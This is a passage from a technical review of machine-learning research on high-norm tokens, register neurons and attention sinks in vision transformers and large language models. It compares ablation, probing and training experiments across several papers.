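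This replaces a judgement from a plot with a measurement, which should help with unfamiliar models. The user must still choose several numbers, including how many layers, patches and neurons to keep. The neuron ranking has the same two weaknesses as the original. It doesn't compare outliers with ordinary patches, and it ignores the output vectors.

### Moving the high norms to another patch

A neuron that fires at outlier patches might only be responding to whatever makes them outliers. The search can't rule this out, because it selects neurons for firing there. Jiang and colleagues therefore changed the activations while the model was running:

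1. For each register neuron, find its highest activation over all the tokens of the image.
2. Write that value into the neuron's activation at a patch chosen at random.
3. Set the neuron's activation to zero at every other patch.

The weights stay the same, and the later layers run as usual. The high norms should move to the chosen patch if the neurons create the outliers, and stay where they were if the neurons only respond to them.

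At the output, only the chosen patch had a high norm. The [CLS] token's attention in the last layer also moved to that patch, which is the best evidence that the high norms cause the attention sinks. The experiment gave the same result in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 Large.

It also works for several patches at once. Jiang and colleagues made outliers appear in different numbers and arrangements, including a heart shape. A heart needs adjacent outliers, and many of its patches may lie on an object where the model would never have produced one. The later layers evidently allow high-norm tokens anywhere and in any number. The tendency of outliers to appear on plain background must therefore come from whatever makes the register neurons fire.

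In one experiment on OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero everywhere and added a fixed attention bias to each head to make up for the missing outliers. High-norm patches no longer appeared in any layer, so no other neurons had taken over producing them. Without the attention bias, accuracy falls sharply, for reasons the next section explains.

Darcet and colleagues found that when DINOv2 is trained with registers, all the high norms end up in the registers. Jiang and colleagues got the same result in an already trained model by moving the high norms to an added token. The norms of trained registers seem to cluster at a few fixed values, unlike those of the original outliers, and this difference remains unexplained.

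### Two controls

Jiang and colleagues tested whether copying the peak activations of any ten neurons to one patch would make it an outlier. They repeated the experiment on OpenCLIP with random neurons, taking as many from each layer as there were register neurons in it. When they copied each neuron's highest activation to a random patch, the patch's norm stayed low.

This is a fairly weak control, because most neurons never reach activations as high as those of register neurons. The second control gave each random neuron the highest activation of the corresponding register neuron instead of its own. The chosen patch again did not become an outlier. High activations are therefore not enough, and register neurons must differ in what they add to the token when they fire.

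The effect of register neurons could come from the direction of their output vectors or from the length. Register neurons may have longer output vectors than random neurons, and neither control corrects for that. One could scale up the random neurons' output vectors to match and repeat the second control. If the patch still didn't become a high-norm token, the effect would have to depend on direction.

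### Why so few neurons are enough

The output weights suggest that direction does matter. Jiang and colleagues took four register neurons from layer 5 of OpenCLIP and plotted the size of their output weights in each of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Certain dimensions, such as 579 and 408, had large weights across the register neurons, a pattern that four random neurons from the same layer did not share. This pattern fits a 2024 finding by Sun and colleagues that the outlier patches of vision transformers have massive activations in a few particular dimensions.

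An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a token has 768 coordinates with a typical size of 0.5, which gives it a norm of about 14:

$$\sqrt{768\times 0.5^2}\approx 13.9$$

Four neurons now fire at this token with an activation of 8, and each has an output weight of 3 in the same dimension. Together they add 4 × 8 × 3 = 96 to that one coordinate. The norm becomes

$$\sqrt{13.9^2+96^2}\approx 97$$

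The token's norm is now seven times as large, although 767 of its coordinates haven't changed. It would pass the cutoff of 75 that Jiang and colleagues used for OpenCLIP. If the four neurons had each added 24 to a different dimension instead, the norm would only have reached about 50.

The next block receives a normalised copy of this token. Before the four neurons fired, the token's normalised coordinates had a typical size of 1. Afterwards, the large coordinate is about 27 and the other 767 shrink to about 0.14. Layer normalisation can give a single coordinate out of 768 a value of at most about 27.7, before the learned scale. If a head's key weights respond to the large coordinate, every token changed in this way gets an unusually large key, so a high norm can lead to an attention sink one layer later.

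The example assumes that the four weights have the same sign. The paper's plots show only absolute values, so we can't tell from them whether the weights of different register neurons add up or cancel. A neuron's large activations are always positive, so weights of opposite sign would work against each other. The weights probably don't mostly cancel, because moving these neurons' activations in the relocation experiment produces an outlier.

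*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, states the mechanism as a formal proposition. According to the proposition, a background token's vector after a layer is roughly its previous vector plus the sum of the register neurons' outputs, so its norm grows steadily with depth. This formula is the ordinary MLP update with the other neurons left out, and the paper takes its premises from Jiang and colleagues, so the proposition adds no new evidence. Steady growth also doesn't fit OpenCLIP or DINOv2 Large very well, since their outliers appear at one particular layer.

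### An explanation from the weight matrices

A year before the discovery of register neurons, *SINDER* (2024) proposed an explanation of DINOv2's high-norm tokens that doesn't mention individual neurons. It found that high-norm tokens in the same image point in nearly the same direction, and compared this to the power method from linear algebra. If you repeatedly multiply a vector by the same matrix, it turns towards the matrix's leading eigenvector wherever it started, and it grows without limit if the corresponding eigenvalue is greater than 1. On this view, the layers of DINOv2 stretch vectors in one direction, and some tokens turn towards that direction and grow.

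The singular values of a weight matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. Capping the singular values of all the linear layers in DINOv2 weakened the high-norm tokens.

The two accounts may well describe the same weights. In the invented example, four columns of the MLP's output matrix have a 3 in the same row. Those four entries alone give the matrix a singular value of at least 6, in a direction close to the shared dimension. A small group of neurons that write to the same dimensions would therefore appear as a large singular value in an analysis of the whole matrix. Capping that value would weaken all of those neurons together.

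The two explanations make slightly different predictions. In a purely linear network, every token would turn towards the favoured direction, and those already closer to it would align first. But most tokens in DINOv2 keep ordinary norms through all the layers. A neuron with a non-linearity explains this more naturally, since it can add 24 to one token and almost nothing to another. The relocation experiment is also more specific than the capping experiment, which changes every linear layer at once and so can't show which of them matter.

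### What decides which patch?

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only neurons, and that attention layers and position embeddings may also help create the outliers. Register neurons control where the high norms appear, but something else makes these neurons fire at particular patches.

MLP neurons process one token at a time, so whatever distinguishes the chosen patch of sky from its neighbours must already be in its token's vector when it reaches the register neurons. This information can come from the patch's pixels, its position embedding, or the attention blocks of earlier layers.

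Pixels and position both have some influence on which tokens get high norms, since the outliers tend to appear in plain areas and form stripes in the official DINOv2 model. But plainness doesn't explain why one patch in a clear sky becomes an outlier when its neighbors are just as plain, and the outliers remained after the change that removed the stripes. Position embeddings can therefore affect where high norms appear without being the reason they exist.

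Attention's contribution is the hardest to judge. The norms jump after an MLP block, which shows that attention doesn't add most of the length, but it could still affect which patches become outliers. If one outlier makes another nearby less likely, attention has to be involved, because no other part of the layer moves information between tokens. Alternatively, patches might not affect each other this way. Each patch of sky might differ slightly from the next, and the early register neurons might fire only above a threshold that few patches reach. Replacing the pixels of a patch that normally becomes an outlier would help distinguish these possibilities. If a neighbouring patch then became an outlier with its own pixels and position unchanged, the effect must have reached it through attention.

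*Mind the Spike* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a different kind of network, models that pass image tokens to a language model. Some of these tokens develop massive activations inside the language model. When the researchers scaled down the tokens from one region of the image before they entered the language model, the massive activation moved to that region. Plain sky might be a similarly weak input to a ViT, but this is only an analogy until someone scales down patches in a ViT and checks whether the register neurons then activate on them.

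*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) offers an explanation for the preference for background. It found that the patches most similar to the [CLS] token lie mostly in the background, from the start of training. The paper attributes this to a shortcut in which the network spreads information about the object into background patches, which it can do because the loss applies only to the whole image and attention is global. Using larger patches, which leaves fewer background tokens, and restricting attention to small windows each reduced the bias but slightly lowered classification accuracy.

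That might explain why background patches are involved, but a patch can resemble the [CLS] token without having a high norm. A general bias towards the background also doesn't explain why one patch of sky becomes a high-norm token and its neighbour doesn't.

### How far the finding extends

The relocation experiment is convincing for the two models that Jiang and colleagues analysed in detail, although they ran the random-neuron controls only on OpenCLIP. They also applied their search to OpenAI's original CLIP. When they moved its high norms onto misleading text in photographs, the share of images that the text caused CLIP to misclassify fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. They used 100 of about 100,000 neurons in a CLIP ViT-L/14 that serves as the image encoder of a vision-language model. The experimenter sets the number of neurons selected, which ranges from 10 to 100 across the models, so it isn't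 a count of the register neurons a model has.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method independently on DINOv2 Base. They marked patches with norms more than ten times the median in 32 images, ranked the neurons of layers 0 to 8 by their activity there, and moved the top 2 or the top 50 to an added token. After layer 8, these were the norms of the remaining patches:

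| DINOv2 Base | Longest patch token relative to the median | Share of variance in a single direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.2 times | 96.2% |
| 2 neurons moved | 18.6 times | 75.7% |
| 50 neurons moved | 2.3 times | 4.0% |
| Trained with registers | 1.7 times | 4.0% |

Two neurons account for a large part of the effect, but removing it takes many more. The last column also supports the idea that the neurons write in a shared direction. In the unchanged model, 96% of the variation between patch vectors lies along one line, and moving 50 neurons brings this down to the level of a model trained with registers. Delisle and Tan did not include a random-neuron control, so their experiment is weaker evidence than the original on whether these neurons are special. Still, moving 50 arbitrary neurons seems unlikely to reduce the ratio from 57 to 2.

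Delisle and Tan's result helps with a disagreement from the previous section. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no separate group of high-norm tokens in DINOv2 Base, but they measured the norms at the output. Delisle and Tan measured them after layer 8, where layers are numbered 0 to 11. Both can be right if the last three layers shrink the outliers again, much as the last layer of DINOv2 Large does. The choice of images may also matter, because Delisle and Tan used CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide and look very smooth when enlarged. Their result also makes it more plausible that Varma and colleagues found real outliers at layer 8 of DINOv2 Small, though nobody has shown that the Small model has a separate group there.

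None of these experiments covers DeiT-III, SigLIP2 or the giant DINOv2. The giant DINOv2 is the most important omission, because much of what is known about the contents of high-norm tokens comes from that model.

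## Do high-norm tokens store image information or act as a constant?

Researchers disagree about what high-norm tokens do. Darcet and colleagues concluded from their probes that the network uses them to store information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed instead, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, that the tokens act as a fixed bias, giving each attention head a key and a value that stay the same whatever the image shows.

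Deleting high-norm tokens should lower accuracy whether they store image information or act as a constant. Replacing a token with its average over many images should lower accuracy if the token stores image information that the network needs, but change almost nothing if it acts as a bias.

### What a constant does for an attention head

Sun and colleagues split a head's output for token i into the part that comes from the attention sinks, the set C, and the part that comes from all other tokens:

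$$o_i=\sum_{j\in C}a_{ij}v_j+\sum_{j\notin C}a_{ij}v_j$$

They computed both parts in LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta whose sinks are the first word of the text and the first full stop or line break. The sinks' part was nearly identical for every token in a text, and it hardly changed from one text to another. In effect, the head was adding a constant. A model could do the same thing openly, with one extra key k′ and one extra value v′ per head that belong to no token:

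$$o_i=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{D_h}}\,v'+\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h}}\,v_j}{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{D_h}}+\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h}}}$$

This is an attention bias. Every token can attend to it, and k′ and v′ are the same for every image.

An invented example shows why a head might need a sink. The logit, which is the score inside the exponential, is −3 for each of 196 patches and +4 for the sink. (In LLaMA2, too, many ordinary logits are negative and those of the sinks are slightly positive.) The sink contributes e⁴ ≈ 54.6 to the denominator, and the patches together contribute 196 × e⁻³ ≈ 9.8. The sink gets about 85% of the attention, and each patch gets about 0.08%. Without the sink, the patches must share all the attention and each gets 0.51%, about 6.6 times as much.

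If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head adds only 15% of the average patch value to the token, and removing the sink raises this to 100%. A similar increase happens in every head that relied on the sink, so later layers receive far more of the patches' average than they did in training. Deleting a sink can therefore do a lot of damage even if the sink holds no information about the image.

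Even with a constant key and value, the head's output still depends on the image, because the patches' logits affect how much of v′ the head adds. For example, if one patch matches the query well and has a logit of +7, it gets 94% of the attention and the sink's share drops to 5%. The sink works like a threshold that a patch has to exceed before it has much influence.

### Zeroing and averaging massive activations

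Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if it is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median activation in the same layer. For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B has at most four of these among about 40,000 activations. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, about 5.5% of the mean. An activation of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

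The researchers then changed only the massive activations, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. These are the average accuracies on five question-answering and reasoning tests, in per cent:

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 68.95 | 36.75 | 68.94 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 71.94 | 37.50 | 71.92 |

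Zeroing also destroyed the models' ability to predict text. LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 4.88 to 5,729 (lower is better). Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect.

Massive activations also occur in the Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2. Each image has fewer than four, always in the same coordinates but at different patches. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on CLIP ViT-L with the two largest activations. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped significantly when they set these to zero, and negligibly when they set them to their means.

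Zero ablation can't distinguish the two ideas, since both predict damage. Mean ablation is more informative, but here it changed only two numbers and left every other coordinate of the same tokens intact. A CLIP ViT-L token has 1,024 coordinates, and the ordinary ones could still store plenty of information about the image. The result shows that the massive activations behave as constants, but not that the tokens as a whole do.

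### Replacing whole tokens with constants

A stricter test is to replace the whole token. Sun and colleagues did this with the registers of DINOv2 models trained with four of them. In the giant version, the massive activations appear in only one register, the same one for every image, and that register receives most of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer.

They averaged every register at every layer over 10,000 ImageNet training images. Then they ran the models with these averages in place of the registers' real values, so the registers couldn't pass anything about the image to a later layer. They did the same with some masked autoencoders (MAE) that represent an image by the average of its patch tokens. These models leave the extra token from pretraining unused at the output, so it is effectively a register. ImageNet accuracy, in per cent:

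| Model | Unchanged | Registers fixed to their means |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small, 4 registers | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| DINOv2 Base, 4 registers | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| DINOv2 Large, 4 registers | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| DINOv2 giant, 4 registers | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| MAE Base, 1 register | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| MAE Large, 1 register | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| MAE Huge, 1 register | 86.7 | 86.7 |

This is strong evidence that these models don't need image information from their registers to classify ImageNet images. But all of them were trained with registers, and high-norm patches in a model without registers might behave differently.

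Jiang and colleagues tested such a model, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. They first moved its high norms to a test-time register and averaged that register's keys and values over 1,000 images, separately for each head. Then they removed the register, set the register neurons to zero everywhere, and gave each head its average key and value as a fixed k′ and v′.

| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy |
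|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.3% |
| Register neurons zeroed | 55.6% |
| Register neurons zeroed, fixed attention bias added | 71.3% |

The main text of the paper describes the drop as about 20%. It is 15.7 percentage points, or 22% of the original accuracy.

The bias restored all of it, even though the model had no high-norm tokens left in any layer. A constant can therefore replace everything the high-norm tokens contributed to this task. The experiment also explains why zeroing the neurons does damage: most of the damage comes from removing the sink, as in the example with 196 patches, rather than from losing information about the image.

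Another result from Jiang and colleagues fits the bias interpretation less well. They measured what registers add to the other tokens in the last attention layer of DINOv2 Large. Spreading the register neurons' activations over five test-time registers instead of one barely changed this contribution (cosine similarity 0.985). When they imitated a trained model's four registers with one token, taking the largest value in each coordinate across the four, the similarity was 0.834. They infer that trained registers mainly hold large activations but may do something else as well. However, the merged token is a crude imitation, which may explain part of the mismatch.

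### Other tokens take over

All of these experiments remove or fix the sink permanently. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* that CLIP ViT-L/14 can form a new sink when only the token is removed and the neurons are left alone. An image normally has two or three massive tokens in this model. The researchers masked the strongest one from layer 9 onwards, so that no token could attend to it, and reran the model up to layer 13. Another token became massive and drew the attention instead. When they masked that one too, a third replaced it, and the substitutes appeared in a roughly fixed order.

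Lu and colleagues looked for each new sink by checking whether the [CLS] token attended to another token more than to itself. They call the substitutes "artifact tokens", but "reserve tokens" is clearer because these tokens look ordinary until the stronger ones are gone.

The reserve tokens also help explain why one patch of sky becomes an outlier and its neighbour doesn't, a question from the previous section. When Lu and colleagues switched off attention in layers 9 to 12, some reserve tokens became massive without any masking. The MLPs of layers 11 and 12 add most of the outliers' length, but attention in layers 9 and 10 determines which candidates grow. Candidates suppress each other through attention, and one that starts slightly larger suppresses the others more than they suppress it. So at least in this model, an outlier makes other outliers less likely. Whether a patch becomes a candidate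 is determined before layer 9.

What masking does to the model depends on the layer. Lu and colleagues measured this on COCO, a set of photographs with captions, by matching photographs to their captions. They replaced the sinks with copies of the nearest normal tokens at one layer at a time:

- Before the massive tokens formed, this had no effect, because other tokens became sinks.
- After they had formed, replacing the massive tokens alone lowered performance a little.
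- Replacing the massive and the reserve tokens together at that stage lowered it considerably.
- In the final layers, replacing them improved the results.

This explains why OpenCLIP did so badly in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. They silenced the register neurons at every patch, so no token could take over. When Lu and colleagues masked tokens early on, the neurons could still fire at other tokens.

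The takeover doesn't rule out storage, since a substitute could collect the same information again from the patches. The gains from replacing the sinks in the final layers are harder to reconcile with storage. If the [CLS] token retrieved image information from the sinks in those layers, replacing them should lower performance. Instead, the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right COCO photograph first rose from 35.3% to 37.5%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.96% to 76.26%. The ImageNet accuracy of DINOv2 Large stayed at 78.62%. Its segmentation score on PASCAL VOC 2012 rose from 77.5 to 79.7, probably because normal patch vectors replaced ones that had lost their local content.

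Lu and colleagues also found that massive tokens have unusually small value vectors once they have formed, which agrees with the short values Baxevanakis and colleagues found in DINOv2 Large and OpenCLIP Base. A head that gives 85% of its attention to a token with a tiny value adds very little to the residual stream, so attending to the sink mostly turns the head off.

### Evidence that the tokens carry image information

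The probes of Darcet and colleagues remain to be explained, and Jiang and colleagues got similar results from test-time registers in DINOv2 Large. They trained a linear probe on one token at a time, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | [CLS] | Patch at the centre | High-norm patch | Trained register | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.6 | 73.3 | 84.5 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
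| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4 | 88.1 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

The test-time register starts as a vector of zeros for every image, so everything the probe decodes from it must have arrived in the layers, through attention or the activations copied from the register neurons. Starting it from random numbers or the average patch changed its ImageNet score by at most 0.1 points. This token is therefore certainly not a constant, and neither is the high-norm patch it replaces.

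Hong and colleagues compared the test-time register in DINOv2 Large with the plain average of all patch tokens. A probe on the average reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet, against 84.5% for the register. They describe register features as clearly better than patch averaging, but a 0.1-point difference doesn't support that, and their modified register reached only 84.8%. If the average included the high-norm patches, some of its accuracy may come from them. But high probe accuracy may not require a token that specifically stores image information. A token that receives weighted sums of patch values over several layers could end up with much the same information as a by-product.

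#### Do registers dominate the [CLS] token?

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, present the strongest evidence that the network itself uses what is in its registers. They studied DINOv2 models of all four sizes, each with four registers. In the Small and Base models, the [CLS] token of the last layer attends mainly to patches. In the Large and giant models, it attends much more to registers, although the split in the giant model varies a lot from image to image.

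To see what this attention contributes, they let the [CLS] token in the last layer attend only to the patches or only to the registers. They compared the outputs with the normal output using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors place the same images close together. In the Small and Base models, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. The patch-only match got worse as the models got larger, and in the giant model the registers alone matched the normal output better. A classifier trained on the normal output also did badly on patch-only outputs from the two larger models.

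CKA first subtracts the average over all images, so a contribution that was the same for every image would not affect the score. The registers' contribution must therefore depend on the image.

Lappe and Giese also explain how a token can seem constant even though it varies between images. *SINDER*, as they describe it, concluded that high-norm tokens don't depend on the image because they point in nearly the same direction for every image. Lappe and Giese also found a nearly constant direction for the longest register of the giant model, whose average cosine similarity between images was 0.9989 just before the last layer. But a few enormous coordinates dominate this number. If each image's deviation from the shared direction is unrelated to the others, a similarity of 0.9989 corresponds to a deviation of about 3.3% of the shared part's length. This register is roughly ten times as long as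 other tokens, so the deviation would be about a third of the length of an ordinary token, which is enough to hold a lot of information about the image.

A linear probe can give the enormous coordinates a small weight and use the rest. The attention heads can also use the rest, because the layer normalisation before the last attention block shrinks the enormous coordinates relative to the others. The learned scale must cause this, since dividing all coordinates by the same number would not change their proportions.

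#### Registers as a hint for an image generator

Hong and colleagues tested whether another model could use this information. They blended a register-derived vector from DINOv2 Large into the first of the 32 tokens from which a frozen decoder builds an image. They then adjusted that token until the image matched a text prompt according to CLIP. They obtained the vector with their own method, RegToken, which selects the register neurons differently and processes the result further.

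The results depended somewhat on which image the vector came from, which suggests that registers hold more than a constant. The table gives the FID, which measures how far the overall statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better), and the SigLIP score, which measures how well the generated images fit the prompt (higher is better).

| Source of the added vector | FID | SigLIP score |
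|---|---|---|
| Same image | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| Another image of the same class | 20.6 | 3.8 |
| Random image | 21.1 | 3.7 |
| No added vector | 21.2 | 3.5 |

The differences are in the direction we would expect if the tokens stored image information, and a vector from a random image barely improved the FID. But the differences are small, and the table has no error bars. The first row also uses the same image that the decoder starts from, so Hong and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic rather than a fair test of generation.

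The plain test-time register of Jiang and colleagues did worse, with an FID of 21.5. This is slightly worse than adding nothing, although the paper's text lists the register among the vectors that improve FID. A plain [CLS] vector gave 20.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what RegToken extracts than of what an ordinary high-norm token contains.

Hong and colleagues think registers describe smooth properties of the scene, such as lighting and layout. However, they measured smoothness between neighboring coordinates of the register vector, not across the image. This measure correlated only weakly with the share of smooth structure in the pixels (0.22 in DINOv2 and 0.14 in OpenCLIP). Their interpretation is a reasonable guess, but this evidence for it is weak.

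### Readable but not needed

The two sets of results are consistent if the tokens carry information that the network doesn't need for classification. DINOv2 Large with four registers is the most direct test because it has both kinds of measurement. A probe on one of its registers classifies ImageNet images with 83.1% accuracy, yet fixing all four registers at their average values lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.1 points. The [CLS] token can get the same information from the patches.

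The generation experiment is consistent with this, since the researchers pass the register's content to a different model. The result shows that the content is usable but doesn't establish whether the ViT uses it.

Lappe and Giese's results are harder to interpret, because registers seem to dominate what the giant model's [CLS] token receives in the last layer, yet holding them fixed in every layer leaves accuracy at 87.0%. At least two explanations are possible, and both may be true.

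One possibility is that the last attention layer hardly affects the final summary. When Lappe and Giese compared registers with patches, they left out the skip connection, which carries the [CLS] token's earlier value past the attention block. They studied that connection separately, in DINOv2 models without registers. In the giant model, the earlier value dominated the result, and the [CLS] token was already very similar to its final state one layer before the end. If this also holds in models with registers, the registers could dominate the last attention block's output while changing the final summary very little.

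The other explanation follows from the threshold example. A register with a fixed value still contributes a varying amount, because the [CLS] token's query changes with the image. The giant model has 24 heads and four registers, so the last layer multiplies the registers' values by 96 attention weights. These weights can differ between a picture of a dog and one of a truck even if the registers are the same for both. A register-only output could then vary with the image, and give a high CKA, because of information in the [CLS] token's query rather than anything stored in the registers.

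Lappe and Giese's experiment can't separate the effect of these weights from the effect of the registers' contents. Repeating it with every register fixed to its average would separate them. If the result still matched the normal output as closely as before, the variation would have to come from the weights.

"Not needed" has only been shown for ImageNet, however. Sun and colleagues scored their vision models on nothing else, and Jiang and colleagues used only zero-shot ImageNet accuracy to score the fixed attention bias. None of these papers tests mean ablation on:

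- fine-grained classification, such as types of aircraft or models of car
- segmentation and depth estimation
- object discovery
- matching images with captions
- answering questions about an image, with the ViT as the image encoder of a language model

Jiang and colleagues report results for test-time registers on several of these tasks. But a test-time register still changes with the image, so those results don't show that a constant would be enough.

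ImageNet may also be an unusually easy test for the view that high-norm tokens act as a constant bias. In the giant DINOv2 model, these tokens had a small advantage over normal ones on ImageNet but a very large one on aircraft types and car models. If the network depends on information stored in high-norm tokens, that dependence is more likely to appear on fine-grained tasks like these. This could be tested by holding the giant model's registers constant and measuring its accuracy on aircraft, which would require training a new linear classifier but not retraining the ViT.

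## What in training makes high-norm tokens appear?

Darcet and colleagues could not determine which part of training makes high-norm tokens appear, and in 2026 Baxevanakis and colleagues still called the cause an open question. The four main candidates are the softmax in attention, losses that apply to the whole image, weights that amplify one direction, and position embeddings. The softmax has the best experimental support, but most of that evidence comes from language models. The remedy that works in GPT-2 left some high-norm patches in a large vision model.

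### Training time, depth and size

Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm tokens appeared in DINOv2's giant model only after about a third of training. In the finished model, these tokens separate from the others around layer 15 of 40. Among six model sizes from Tiny to giant, only Large, Huge and giant had high-norm tokens.

The 7-billion-parameter test run in *DINOv3* shows that high-norm patches can appear before a third of training is over. The full recipe lasts a million steps, and the test model already had them after 150,000. The recipe keeps the learning rate constant after a 100,000-step warm-up, so high norms evidently don't require a falling learning rate.

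The depth at which the norms jump also varies between models. The jump occurs in layer 18 of 24 (75% of the depth) in DINOv2 Large, in layer 7 of 12 (58%) in OpenCLIP Base, and at 38% of the depth in a third model.

The size curve is the least reliable of the three because it uses norms at the output. Delisle and Tan found patches with 57 times the median norm inside DINOv2 Base, a size at which the curve shows no high-norm tokens. Sun and colleagues checked every layer and name DINOv2 Small as a model without massive activations. The threshold may therefore lie between Small and Base. Both have 12 layers, but Base is twice as wide (768 against 384), so width might matter more than depth here.

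Model size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenCLIP Base has clear high-norm tokens. Something about the data or the objective must lower the model size at which these tokens appear.

DINO and MAE are the usual exceptions, but DINO may not be a real one, because it was tested at the Small and Base sizes, where DINOv2 also has no separate high-norm group at the output. A Large DINO model might well have one. Model size is a less likely explanation for MAE, since Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in its Large version.

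### The softmax and heads with nothing to add

*Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) linked outliers to the rule that a head's attention weights add up to one. Under this rule, a head with nothing to add must still put its attention somewhere, so it needs a sink.

This could explain why the outliers take time to grow. Suppose 196 patches have equal logits and the logit of the sink is m points higher. The patches together still receive

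$$\frac{196}{196+e^{m}}$$

of the attention. Reducing this to 1% takes a gap of 9.9 points, 0.1% takes 12.2, and 0.01% takes 14.5. The share never reaches zero. As long as the leftover attention does any harm, gradient descent will keep widening the gap.

It's less obvious why the norms have to become so large. A head computes its keys from normalised tokens. In the invented example with four register neurons, a token at seven times its original norm already had nearly the largest possible normalised coordinate, so increasing its norm further would hardly change its key. One plausible reason is that a longer vector keeps its direction better when later blocks add to it, so the token can serve as a sink for many layers. The experiments below don't test this.

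#### Training GPT-2 with a built-in sink

Sun and colleagues tested the softmax explanation by training several versions of GPT-2, a small language model, from scratch. Each main run lasted 50,000 steps and used about 2 billion tokens of text.

| Version of GPT-2 | What it adds | Massive activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Yes |
| Sink token | One learned token at the start of every text | Yes |
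| Attention bias | A learned key and value in each head | No |
| Zero bias | A key and value fixed at zero | Yes |
| Extra coordinate | One more learned coordinate in the queries and keys | Yes |
| Constant output | A learned vector added to the attention output | Yes |

The first three versions all scored 3.04 on held-out text. The paper calls this score perplexity, but it is more likely the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. The comparison between versions is valid in either case.

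In the version with the attention bias, most attention went to the added key, even in the first layers. The largest activations grew gradually with depth instead of jumping. So this model still had an attention sink, but creating it no longer required a massive activation.

The sink token didn't have this effect, probably because it passes through the residual stream like any other token. Each head computes the sink's key from that token's vector, so something in the vector still has to set it apart at every layer. An attention bias bypasses the residual stream because each head stores the bias's key directly. A register in a ViT works like the sink token, which would explain why training with registers moves the high norms into the registers instead of removing them.

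The failure of the zero bias is a problem for the simplest form of the softmax explanation. Evan Miller proposed the zero bias in 2023 under the name "softmax-off-by-one". It adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. If high-norm tokens appeared only because the weights had to sum to one, this change should have prevented them.

There are at least two possible reasons why it didn't. The first is that the zero key's logit is always 0, so a head can put nearly all its attention there only by pushing every other logit far below zero. For 196 patches with equal logits to receive a total of 1% of the attention, each logit would have to be −9.9. With a learned key, the head can raise the sink's logit instead. The second is that heads use the sink to add a constant, which a value of zero can't supply. A version with a learned key and a zero value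 would distinguish the two, but Sun and colleagues didn't include one.

#### How far the GPT-2 result extends

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 50 billion tokens, about 25 times the original number. The attention bias again made the largest activations much smaller, but the model scored worse than standard GPT-2 throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion. The finding of "the same performance" therefore applied to the held-out text that Sun and colleagues used, but not to HellaSwag.

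Owen and colleagues then trained a LLaMA model with a billion parameters, a more modern design, on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over several question-answering and reasoning tests, in per cent:

| LLaMA-1B trained with | Largest activation | Median activation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3 |
| Attention bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6 |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5 |
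| Attention bias and weight rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9 |
| Dynamic Tanh and weight rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3 |

Weight rescaling controls the spread of the weights during training. Dynamic Tanh replaces the normalisation layers with a function that squashes large numbers.

The attention bias did not change the largest activation in this model. The heads attended to the added key in layers 3 to 6, then to the start-of-text token again. Training evidently produced a sink in the residual stream even though every head already had its own sink.

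Attention also stayed concentrated on a few tokens in every version, including those whose largest activation was below 50. Massive activations can therefore cause attention sinks, but sinks can also form without them. This weakens one step in the softmax explanation, since heads may need a sink without needing an enormous vector.

GPT-2 may also be a poor guide to ViTs because it barely depends on its massive activations. Owen and colleagues set massive activations to zero in the public versions of GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles changed by at most 0.15. Doing the same to Mistral-7B raised perplexity from 5 to about 26 million. OpenCLIP Base is closer to Mistral, losing 15.7 points of accuracy when its register neurons are set to zero. Training can apparently produce massive activations whether or not the finished model depends on them.

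### Three remedies in a 7-billion-parameter ViT

*DINOv3* reports the most direct test on a vision model in its appendix. Researchers at Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 150,000 steps, once with each of three remedies and once with none. They measured ImageNet accuracy with a linear probe, and segmentation quality on ADE20k, where a model labels every pixel of a scene.

| Remedy | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k score | High-norm patches |
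|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 53.2 | Yes |
| 4 registers | 86.6 | 53.0 | No |
| Attention bias | 86.5 | 52.7 | Fewer, but some remain |
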